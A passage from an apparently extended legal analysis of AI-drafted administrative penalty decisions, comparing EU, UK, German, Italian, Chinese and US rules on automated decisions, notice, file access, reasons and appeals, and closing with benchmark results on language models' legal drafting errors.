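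Many inspected parties could not rely on Article 22, because it protects only natural persons. A baker who trades in her own name can use it, but if she runs the bakery through a limited company and the authority fines the company, she normally cannot, even if the file contains a lot of personal data about her and her staff. Owners of small companies may be the most exposed to a careless draft, because they have neither this protection nor a legal department.

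In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not specify what an official must read or for how long, but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but are not bound by it.

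The EU and UK differ more in the consequences of failing the test than in the test itself. The EU rule prohibits significant automated decisions, with exceptions. The UK Act generally permits them if the person is informed and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, although it sets tighter limits where sensitive data, such as health data, are involved. A British authority whose officials sign decisions without reviewing them would therefore owe a sole trader these safeguards, but would not necessarily have acted without power under data protection law. It could still lose a challenge under ordinary administrative law, because an official who is given a decision by statute is expected to make it.

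### When the EU AI Act treats the tool as high-risk

The EU AI Act regulates the tool more than the individual decision, and its strictest oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. The classification of stand-alone software depends on whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas that include employment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot make a listed system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved.

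Ordinary inspections of businesses are not on the list. The closest heading for a penalty notice is law enforcement, but the European Commission reads that heading as covering criminal offences, and expressly excludes administrative offences and the administrative work of tax and customs authorities. The boundary may be hard to draw, because the Commission's example of administrative work is compliance checks "that are not punitive in nature", and a fine usually is punitive. The Commission also acknowledges that a national label does not settle whether an offence is criminal, because EU courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

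An inspectorate that also prosecutes could therefore use a listed system in one part of its work and an unlisted one in another. Its tool would be listed if it evaluated the reliability of witness statements for a prosecution, but probably not if it drafted an improvement order for the same workplace.

The rule is stricter for courts, because Annex III includes software that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. No heading covers a drafting tool that does much the same for a food inspectorate, even though an unappealed fine binds a bakery as firmly as a judgment would. Legislators may have thought the right to go to court was enough protection. That makes sense for a large company, but less so for a baker whose lawyer would cost more than the fine.

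Tools that draft decisions about welfare benefits, asylum or residence permits are likely to be on the list. Their providers could then invoke Article 6(3), which exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people.

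The Commission reads "preparatory" narrowly. A tool that gives an official the relevant provisions, the rules on jurisdiction and the internal guidelines may qualify, because it does not evaluate the case. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not qualify, and a draft decision normally contains both. If EU law applied to them, the assistants in New Zealand and Tatarstan that answer questions about the rules would so be easier to exempt than the penalty tool in Luohu.

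Splitting the tool into parts does not secure the exemption either. Software that files documents into fixed folders performs a procedural task, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" already affects the assessment. The Commission also treats components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision. A program that only extracts dates and temperatures from notes could be exempt on its own but lose the exemption when its output is used in a draft refusal of benefits.

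The exemption for improving completed human work is more promising because it could cover a tool that makes an official's finished text clearer without changing anyone's rights or legal position. Ofsted's design, in which the inspector enters her judgement first, would probably not qualify if it were used for benefit decisions in the EU. The official would have completed the judgement, but the tool would still find the supporting facts and write the reasons.

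Officials may also draft with a general-purpose chatbot. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An authority can also take on a provider's duties by adapting a system that was not high-risk to a listed high-risk purpose. An authority that builds a benefits-drafting tool on a general model could therefore be responsible for the system's design as well as its use.

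Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse what it proposes. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a decision record, because an appeal can easily take longer.

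These articles come closer than most laws to describing meaningful review, but they mainly regulate what the official is able to do. A trained official with full authority and a well-designed screen can still approve a draft in ten seconds. The Act does not say that such a decision is void, so the person affected would have to rely on national administrative law to argue that it is.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory structures. Systems in service before that date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, where public authorities are the intended users, providers and authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a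 change. An authority could introduce a benefits-drafting tool in 2027 and run it for more than two years before the oversight duties apply. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change and bring the date forward.

Under the Omnibus, a provider that exempts a system under Article 6(3) must still register it, though with less information, and document why the exemption applies. The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which covers all AI systems. Authorities must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they are AI-literate. For an official who signs decisions at a food inspectorate whose tool is not high-risk, this may be the most relevant duty in the Act.

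The Commission's reading of the list could still change, because the guidelines it published in May 2026 are a draft for consultation. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Decisions that involve discretion

Some countries, including Germany and South Korea, prohibit fully automated decisions where the authority has discretion. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning room to apply a vague legal term with limited review by the courts. Article 20 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration allows fully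 automated decisions, including those made with AI, where a statute provides for them and the authority has no discretion. In both countries, a fully automated system could not choose between warning a bakery and closing it. German regulatory fines follow a separate statute, so section 35a mainly concerns orders, permits and similar acts.

These limits apply only to full automation, and an authority can avoid them by having an official handle the case. Neither provision specifies how much the official has to do. Germany's rules on discretion address this better. If a statute gives an authority discretion and the authority does not exercise it, the decision is unlawful and a court can annul it. An official who signs a closure order because the tool proposed it, without considering whether a milder measure would do, has failed to exercise that discretion. However, the court will look for signs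 of the choice in the written reasons, and a language model can easily write a paragraph weighing closure against a warning even if no official considered the warning.

Under section 24 of the same German Act, an authority that uses automatic equipment to issue administrative acts must also take account of facts supplied by the party that matter in the individual case and that the automatic procedure would miss. If the baker explains that staff were defrosting the cold store, the authority must consider that explanation even if its form has no field for it.

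In 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, moved away from a ban on using algorithms for discretionary decisions. The cases arose from a national recruitment and transfer plan in which an algorithm had sent teachers to schools far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences. In April (judgment 2270), the court accepted algorithms for standardised procedures that leave no room for discretion, provided that people could find out how they worked and judges could review them. In December (judgment 8472), it saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions, but it required that the algorithm be knowable and non-discriminatory and that it not be the only basis for the decision. A person must be able to check the automated result at some point in the procedure and confirm or refute it.

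The Italian test suits drafting tools better than the German and Korean bans do because it also applies where a human takes part. The test is whether the official could have refuted the draft, which requires access to the evidence, enough time and the formal power to refuse. But the court developed it for an algorithm that applied fixed criteria, which an expert could in principle reconstruct. Part of a language model's process remains unexplained even when the prompts and retrieved documents are known.

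Law 132 of 2025 then put some of this into statute. Italian authorities may use AI to support their decisions, but must ensure that people can learn how it works and trace its use. The person who takes the decision keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for it. An official therefore cannot blame the software, but she also remains responsible if her superiors give her 60 drafts to sign in a day and too little time to check them.

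In November 2026 Russia's deputy economy minister, Alexei Khersontsev, said he expected parliament to pass amendments on AI in state inspections by the end of the year. According to Парламентская газета's *Поправки о применении ИИ в надзорной деятельности хотят принять до 2027 года* (2026), they would let authorities use AI to analyse data about businesses, mainly to find those most likely to be breaking the rules. Khersontsev gave a similar assurance that the technology would give hints and the inspector would make the final decision. That assurance will mean little for drafted decisions unless the law also sets out what an inspector must do before adopting a hint.

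A Canadian judge, by contrast, gave the use of AI little weight. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian businessman challenged the refusal of a work permit by an officer who did not believe he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that the decision came from Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process applications. The department describes Chinook as a tool for displaying information, without AI or any power to decide, but Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input. He found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision, and held that the court had to ask whether it was reasonable in light of the record, regardless of any use of AI. He dismissed the application.

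Examining the result has some merit, because the court does not have to guess what the official was thinking, and a bad decision is no better because a human wrote it. If the bakery's fine rests on another company's offence, the baker should win whoever wrote the decision. But a court reviewing for reasonableness relies on the record and the stated reasons, and a drafting tool can produce reasons that fit the record it selected. If the note about defrosting is missing from that record, the fine may look reasonable to a judge.

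## How the inspected party can see, answer and appeal a drafted decision

The baker knows that her staff were defrosting the cold store, but the judge may never learn this. Whether she can get it into the record depends on contestability, which is her practical ability to understand the decision, answer it and have it corrected. The law protects this ability through notice of the case, access to the file, a chance to reply, reasons specific to her case and an appeal. These safeguards are much older than language models, and she can use them without proving that software wrote any part of the decision.

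### Notice before the decision

Article 44 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, requires an authority to tell the party, before imposing a penalty, what it proposes, the facts, reasons and legal basis, and the party's rights to respond. If the authority skips this step or refuses to hear the reply, Article 62 forbids it to impose the penalty, unless the party has expressly given up the right to respond. A builder in Luohu should therefore receive a notice before the environmental bureau issues a decision written with AI. 凌 does not explain when the builder's reply enters the process. If the bureau generated the notice and the decision together, the decision would already be written when the official read the reply.

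Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken, to see their file, and to receive reasons for the decision. The article binds only the EU's own institutions, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014). But in *Sopropé* (2008), a Portuguese customs case, the Court held that the right to be heard is also a general principle that national authorities must respect when they apply EU law. The principle therefore binds a food inspectorate that enforces EU hygiene rules, but not a town that enforces a purely local noise rule, which has to follow only its national law.

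The due process clauses of the US Constitution require at least notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker when the government takes someone's property. They protect companies, such as an incorporated bakery, as well as individuals, whereas Article 22 of Europe's GDPR protects only individuals.

How much a notice helps depends on its detail. Suppose the baker learns from the notice that the authority measured 9 degrees, relies on section 21 and proposes a fine of 3,000 euros. Her ability to contest the three errors in the draft then differs for each error.

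| Error | Could the owner notice it? | What would prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The draft omits the defrosting | Yes, if she or her staff remember the visit | The inspector's original notes |
| The authority doubled the fine for another company's offence | Only if the notice explains the amount | The register entry, with the company number |
| Section 21 binds only warehouses that store food for others | Probably not without legal advice | The clause that sets out whom section 21 binds |

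The original notes are essential for only one of the three errors, the one about the defrosting. The owner can remember the defrosting without them, but if she was away that day and the employee has since left, she may need the notes to discover the error. For the doubled fine, one sentence would be enough: "We doubled the basic amount of 1,500 euros because of an earlier offence." The owner would see the error because she knows she has no earlier offence. The section 21 error is harder to spot because she has no reason to doubt an accurate quotation from a real law, and the inspector's notes don't cover it. The authority could help by stating in the notice why each section applies to her kind of business. An official who had to explain why section 21 applies to this bakery might also notice the mistake.

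### Access to the file

Access to the file matters even for facts the owner already knows. Without evidence, her account of the defrosting may sound like an excuse, but if she can quote the inspector's own note, the authority has to explain why it left the note out.

In *Ispas* (2017), a Romanian tax case, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to obtain, on request, the documents in the file that the authority took into consideration. If a drafting tool's extraction prompt dropped the note and the official read only the draft, the authority could say that nobody took the note into consideration. It would be perverse for an authority to withhold a document because its software left it out. EU competition law has a better rule, because the file there includes documents that help the accused company. Under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a company that did not receive such a document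 only has to show that it could have used the document in its defence.

In most cases, the EU regulation on food controls entitles a business to a copy of the inspection record on request. But an authority might prepare this record from the same extracted fields as the draft decision. The baker should therefore ask for the inspector's original notes and photographs, preferably on the day of the visit, before anyone has summarised them.

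Even the complete file has limits as evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records must contain, cites research showing that a record written only by the organisation under scrutiny cannot prove that nothing is missing. If the inspector saw the defrosting but did not write it down, no right of access will help the baker, though her own photographs or a statement from her employee might.

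### The reply

Article 45 of China's penalty law requires the authority to listen fully to the party, check the facts and evidence it offers, and accept those that prove correct. It also prohibits the authority from punishing the party more heavily for defending itself. The party can request a hearing under Article 63 for larger fines, closures and the loss of a licence. An official who did not investigate the case presides over the hearing. The investigators present their evidence, and the party can question it.

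Article 41 of the same law covers penalties based on electronic monitoring. Authorities must check the recordings before using them as evidence, promptly tell the party what the equipment recorded, and make it easy for the party to look up the recording and respond. If the rule covers the AI video and drone patrols in Luohu, it protects builders whose sites no inspector visited. It seems likely to cover at least the fixed cameras.

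These rights depend on someone at the authority being able to change their mind. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tension in the work of a judge, who must be open to persuasion by the parties' arguments, but not unduly so. The same applies to an official. If she pastes the baker's letter into the tool and asks for a revised decision, it may produce a text that politely answers every point, or one that accepts a well-written but false excuse. Either way, she has not considered the baker's arguments herself.

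The official should therefore read the reply herself before she sees a revised draft. Software can help afterwards. The European Commission's examples for courts include a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the judge has not addressed, without suggesting answers. The Commission would exempt such a tool from the high-risk rules. An inspectorate could use the same design to check that its decision answers every point in the baker's letter.

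### How much procedure a 3,000-euro fine deserves

Full hearings in every small case would be slow and expensive. The leading American test for how much procedure due process requires comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the agency told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited him to respond. He disputed one point by letter, and the agency stopped the payments, with an oral hearing available only afterwards. The Supreme Court held 6–2 that due process did not require an earlier hearing.

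The Court weighed three factors. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, together with the probable value of additional safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The baker's private interest is the 3,000 euro fine, which she would recover if she won an appeal. The fine also leaves an offence on the register, which the authority could use to double a later fine. Closing the bakery would be more serious, because the business might not survive until the appeal.

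The risk of error is considerable because the draft reads well and each of its errors is based on something true. Sending the inspected party the notes and the register entry before the decision would expose two of the three errors. An oral hearing would add less because documents can settle both of those points. It would be more useful if the inspector denied that anyone had been defrosting the cold store and the authority had to decide whom to believe.

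As for the government's interest, suppose that sending the file and reading the reply costs 50 euros of staff time, and an oral hearing costs 900. A safeguard pays for itself if

Δp × V > C,

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a wrong fine, V is the amount at stake and C is the cost of the safeguard. With V at 3,000 euros, the written procedure pays for itself if it prevents at least one wrong fine in 60 cases. The hearing would have to prevent 18 in 60. The costs are invented, and the Supreme Court did not reduce its test to a formula. The calculation also leaves out the repeat-offence record and the value people place on having someone listen to them. But it shows why a written exchange is easy to justify even for small fines, while a hearing often is not.

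A drafting tool lowers the cost of writing a detailed notice and assembling the file, so an authority that uses one has a weaker argument that proper notice is too expensive. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article on AI in US government, Caputo (2026) also connects individual explanations with the *Mathews* factors, because these explanations help people recognise when the agency has made a mistake.

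Before his payments stopped, the claimant in *Mathews*, Eldridge, had received a notice, reasons, a summary of the evidence and an invitation to reply. The Court also noted that benefit recipients had full access to the information the agency relied on. Authorities sometimes cite the case to justify giving people fewer safeguards, but an authority that fines the baker before she can respond, and then tells her to appeal, gives her less protection than Eldridge had.

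Urgent danger is an exception. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and the food might poison people in the meantime. An inspector who finds spoiled meat can therefore act at once. The exception does not justify skipping the notice for a fine, because imposing a fine a week earlier protects nobody.

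### Reasons that fit any outcome

After the inspected party replies, the official issues a decision with reasons, which should show why she decided as she did. According to Brandes, the EU's Court of Justice requires a statement of reasons to disclose the authority's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. The Court treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was right.

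A language model can write reasons for an outcome that nobody reached by reasoning. If asked to draft a warning from the bakery file, it will mention that the premises were otherwise clean and the risk was brief. If asked to draft a fine, it will stress the 4 degrees above the limit and the danger to customers. It will probably find reasons for closure too, if asked. All three drafts could be clear and cite real evidence, but the baker would receive only one and could not tell whether the reasons had led to the measure or had been written to justify it.

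Officials also write reasons after making up their minds. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT, OpenAI's language model, with 31 judges who had decided the same experimental appeal in an earlier study. Sympathy for the defendant seemed to influence the judges, but they avoided mentioning it in their reasons. Some reversed the conviction although their reasoning suggested that they meant to affirm it. GPT's explanations looked about as clear and sophisticated as the judges'. The judges had only an hour and the sample was small, so these slips may not be typical. But well-written reasons are weak evidence of how anyone decided, whether a human or a model wrote them.

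Writing the reasons at least gives the official a chance to discover that they don't justify the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the result looked right until they tried to justify it. An official may have the same experience when trying to explain why a bakery needs a warehouse's temperature log, but probably won't if the tool supplies the explanation.

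The main American rule on an agency's reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, citing earlier court rulings on managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. It refused to uphold the order on other grounds, because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself relied on. In 2020 the Court applied the same principle when it set aside the government's decision to end a programme that protected young immigrants from deportation. Brandes summarises the 2020 ruling as letting an agency elaborate later on its original reasons but not add new ones.

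*Chenery* would help the baker if the authority discovered its mistake about section 21 and asked the court to uphold the fine under section 14 instead. A US court would normally refuse. But the rule mainly excludes reasons that government lawyers think of after the decision. A drafting tool supplies reasons before the official signs, so they appear in the signed decision even if they played no part in her thinking.

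A successful challenge to a decision's reasons can also bring only temporary relief. After losing in *Chenery*, the SEC reconsidered the case and made the same order with better reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. That took the agency considerable work, but an authority with a drafting tool could produce a new statement of reasons the same afternoon. German law is more lenient, since it lets an authority supply missing reasons while a court is still hearing the facts. Neither system lets an authority fix a factual error, such as attributing another company's offence to the bakery, by rewriting the reasons.

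Brandes distinguishes between whether a record contains the right elements and whether it is true. He made 164 versions of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were empty. More thorough checks find more defects, but none can detect a false record by examining the record alone.

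Brandes also examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and companies rather than regulators wrote the statements, but they illustrate what organisations already write when they have to give reasons in bulk. A careful machine-written paragraph might be better.

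### The case for machine-written explanations

Caputo argues that AI could help outsiders follow complex agency decisions by translating technical material and answering questions about large files. Agencies need expertise to handle complex problems, but as their work becomes more complex, courts and citizens are less able to follow it. Courts have responded by checking procedure, and agencies by producing ever longer records to defend their decisions. One revision of a US air-quality limit took three years, attracted 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

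Someone who loses a disability claim often gets a form letter that cites obscure criteria. An agency could instead use a model to write a letter explaining that her medical evidence did not rule out desk work, which jobs an expert thought she could still do, and what evidence would help on appeal. The agency could use the same system to explain deadlines to people who can't afford a lawyer.

If the letter had read "We doubled the fine because the register shows a breach at Linden Street Foods two years ago", the baker would have seen the mistake in seconds. A hurried official might have written only "repeat offence", so a machine-written explanation could make the fine easier to challenge, even though the machine made the error.

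Caputo adds that human officials are also hard to scrutinise, and that correcting one does little to correct the rest. If the baker wins because the extraction prompt had no field for circumstances, the authority can add that field, which benefits every business it inspects afterwards.

This argument is persuasive about comprehension but weaker on whether the explanation is true, as Caputo largely accepts. Models can produce plausible rationales that cite factors with no real influence on the result, and agencies might use them to discourage appeals. Caputo suggests tying each explanation to specific evidence, checking the citations against the record and testing whether the stated factors change the system's output in similar cases. Checking the citations would catch invented evidence, and the last test could reveal that a supposedly decisive factor made no difference. But these checks could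 easily miss the bakery draft's omission of the defrosting note, because every citation in the draft is genuine.

Caputo also proposes that courts presume the technical side of an AI-assisted decision reasonable if the agency has documented, tested and independently verified its system. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but the baker, unlike a large company, could not hire someone to look for one. A tool that is right in 99 cases out of 100 can pass an audit and still be wrong about her. The proposal is most convincing for decisions that apply fixed criteria to many similar cases. It is less convincing for deciding whether 3,000 euros is a fair fine for one warm cold store, which is partly a matter of discretion.

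### What the authority has to disclose about the tool

The baker may want to know whether AI wrote the decision, what the unedited draft looked like, which instructions the tool followed and which sources it used. Four sets of rules come close to covering these questions, but each has gaps.

French law deals with the first question most directly. Since the Digital Republic Act of 2016, an authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must say so in the decision. On request, it must also explain how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data were used and where they came from, and the parameters applied to the person's situation. The rule covers software that supports a human decision as well as full automation. But legislators had in mind calculations with parameters and weights, and a language model that writes prose has none that an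 official could usefully list for the baker.

EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it showed her suggested that she was creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

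That last suggestion would work well for the bakery, which could be told, "Without the earlier offence, the fine would have been 1,500 euros." But the right has the same limits as Article 22. The baker would have to show that the official's review was not genuine, and a company would normally have no such right. It may also be impossible to explain what a language model actually did.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court requires them to inform an authority or court, which balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A regulator could do the same if its software supplier objected to disclosing the prompts. The woman, whose case concerned a contract for 10 euros a month, had won a final ruling in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce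 it more than five years later.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even if a person reviewed the AI system's output, which avoids one weakness of the data protection rules. Someone subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the authority for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

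It also covers only systems listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure, and the tool that drafted the bakery's fine is probably not listed. According to the European Commission, software that drafts decisions in small court claims is listed, so a business could ask what the AI did if it lost 3,000 euros in court, but not if an inspectorate fined it the same amount. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, points out that if a provider successfully argues that a listed system performs only a preparatory task, the people affected also lose the right to an explanation.

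The right may also have little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but authorities can argue that it doesn't cover any decisions until those rules start.

The broadest disclosure duty comes from a Dutch judgment that predates today's tools. When Dutch provinces issued permits, they relied on a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on protected nature areas. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a program can be a black box to the people affected and put them at a disadvantage against the authority. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS fully, in good time and on its own initiative. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated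 property valuations for tax.

The AERIUS ruling does not depend on whether a human signed the decision or whether the data are personal, so its reasoning would protect an incorporated bakery. It also applies fairly well to drafting tools. An extraction prompt with no field for circumstances contains a choice about which facts matter, as does a setting that searches the offence register by company name instead of company number. Publishing those choices would let a trade association find any flaws on behalf of all its members. The analogy fails in one respect, because an expert can rerun AERIUS with the same data and expect the same deposition figure, whereas a second run of a language model might produce a different draft.

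### Are drafts confidential?

Authorities usually refuse to hand over drafts. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal documents that precede a decision and form part of the deliberation. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to draft opinions on whether a proposed rule would harm protected species. The usual justification is that officials will write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their drafts.

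*YS and Others* provides some evidence for this concern. The Dutch immigration service used to give applicants the internal memo in which a case officer explained a proposed decision to the official who would sign it. It stopped in 2009 because requests had become a burden, applicants misread the legal analysis and staff were recording less of their internal discussion. The Court of Justice then held that the legal analysis was not personal data that applicants could demand. A survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites also gives some support. Most of those who had seen accountability records change their organisation described the change as positive, but some reported colleagues who adjusted or falsified records.

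This justification is weak for the unedited draft, because the possibility of disclosure will not make a language model's output less frank. It is stronger for an official's comments and edits, which may show her hesitating or disagreeing with a superior. If she signed the draft unchanged, the final decision already contains every word of it, so disclosing the draft would reveal only that she had changed nothing, which the baker would find useful to know. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that an agency cannot use this exemption to keep an internal memo secret once it has expressly adopted the memo as its reasons.

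German procedure offers a reasonable compromise. Parties have no right to see draft decisions during the procedure, but that exclusion ends when the procedure does. An authority that uses a drafting tool could disclose its records in the same order. Before the decision, it would send the evidence, the calculation of the fine and a statement that AI helped to write the text. On appeal, it would add the unedited draft, the prompts and the passages the tool retrieved, after removing other people's confidential data. If the baker could have only one of these documents, she should choose the original notes, because the unedited draft would show her what the official changed but not what the tool had left out.

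### Whether an appeal is enough

An authority with a backlog might prefer to issue drafted decisions quickly and let appeals correct the mistakes. Relying on appeals has legal support. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a 6 million euro competition fine imposed by an administrative authority, even though it considered the fine criminal in nature, because a court with full jurisdiction could review it.

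This approach works only if the appeal body can examine the facts afresh. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), inspectors had prohibited the use of corroded stairs on an oil platform. Chevron later had the metal tested and found it strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal could consider the test results even though the inspectors could not have known them. On such an appeal, the baker could bring her employee, her repair bills and the company register, and the quality of the authority's written reasons would matter much less.

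China's administrative reconsideration procedure also allows a fuller review than most courts do. The reviewing body can examine whether a penalty was appropriate as well as lawful, and the applicant can normally inspect the authority's evidence. In the United States, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to courts with juries. In those cases, an agency's AI-drafted text would be its argument in court, and a jury could reject it.

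An appeal corrects a decision only if someone brings it. A baker who faces a fine of 3,000 euros may pay because a lawyer would cost more, and an owner who believes the quotation from section 21 does not know that she could win. If only one in ten wrongly fined businesses appeals, an appeal body that decides every case correctly still leaves nine in ten of the wrong fines in place. Replying to a notice by letter costs less than appealing, so more businesses are likely to do it.

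Appeals also come late. Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after his benefits were stopped and before his case reached the Supreme Court, as Justice Brennan noted in his dissent. Under British workplace-safety law, an appeal suspends an improvement notice but normally leaves a prohibition notice in force. This makes sense if a staircase may collapse, but a business closed by mistake loses customers while it waits for the appeal and may not get them back if it wins.

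Appeal staff also have backlogs, and an authority may offer them the same drafting tool. If the tool summarises the case from the facts it extracted the first time, the appeal official will read another well-written account that puts the cold store at 9 degrees and doesn't mention defrosting. So she has to start with the inspector's notes and the baker's letter.

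## Tests of language models on legal drafting and reasoning

An appeal official who starts with the inspector's notes can find a fact that the drafting tool left out. Researchers have tried to measure how often models make such mistakes by giving them test cases and scoring their unedited drafts.

Four kinds of error matter most in a drafted decision. The draft may cite law that does not exist or does not apply, such as section 21 in the bakery case. It may state facts that the file does not support, such as a repeat offence that another company committed. It may omit facts that favour the inspected party, such as the defrosting. Or it may propose an unsound measure, such as a fine where a warning would be enough. Models avoid some of these errors much better than others, so a single accuracy figure for "legal AI" is of little use to a regulator.

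### Invented and inapplicable law

Invented citations are the easiest error to count, because a provision either exists or does not. The best models now rarely invent statutes in some tests, such as the NitiBench+ test of Thai law, but progress has been uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also repeats the well-known finding that commercial legal research tools gave false answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries, but that figure comes from an older study and is weak evidence about the tools on sale now.

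A real citation can also be wrong for the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the cited authority supports the specific claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the procedure. The bakery draft's citation of section 21 would fail this test, even though section 21 exists.

The test closest to drafting a whole decision comes from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2025 on the qualifying exam of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote one judgment on the same case, under the exam's time limit and with access to statutes and earlier rulings. The official jury marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 4 Sonnet got 30 and Bielik, a much smaller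 Polish model, got 8.

All three drafts got zero for their use of legal provisions. Together, they cited articles that do not exist, misapplied real ones and relied on irrelevant rulings. The jury admitted that the drafts had at first seemed legally valid. Three drafts on one case cannot establish an error rate, and newer models may well do better. But the jury was made up of people who examine candidates for this job, and they judged the whole text, whereas most tests score short answers.

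An authority could have a second model check the citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could look things up in several steps, had a recall of 84.4 percent, meaning that it caught that share of the errors and missed about one in six. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 55.0 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that are right. The formula is

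F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so these figures imply a precision of about 41 percent, if Liu and colleagues calculated both over the same items. Roughly six in ten warnings would then be false alarms. All five models had trouble with the subtler errors, and GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. Such a checker could still be worth running, because an official can look up a cited section in a minute, but it does not replace looking.

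### Facts that the file does not support

Models are much better at copying facts out of documents. Karp and colleagues also had models extract formal details from 101 procurement appeals, such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid and whether the appellant had notified the other side. GPT-4.1 extracted these details correctly about 98 percent of the time.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, the Chinese environmental enforcement benchmark from July 2026, covers more of an inspectorate's work. Its 2,521 test items draw on complaints, inspection records, monitoring reports, interview transcripts and penalty decisions. Researchers compared each answer with a human-reviewed reference answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5.5, the best model overall, and for the top five models.

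| Task | GPT-5.5 | Range for the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from several pieces of evidence | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| Combining evidence from several sources | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| Finding contradictions in the evidence | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |
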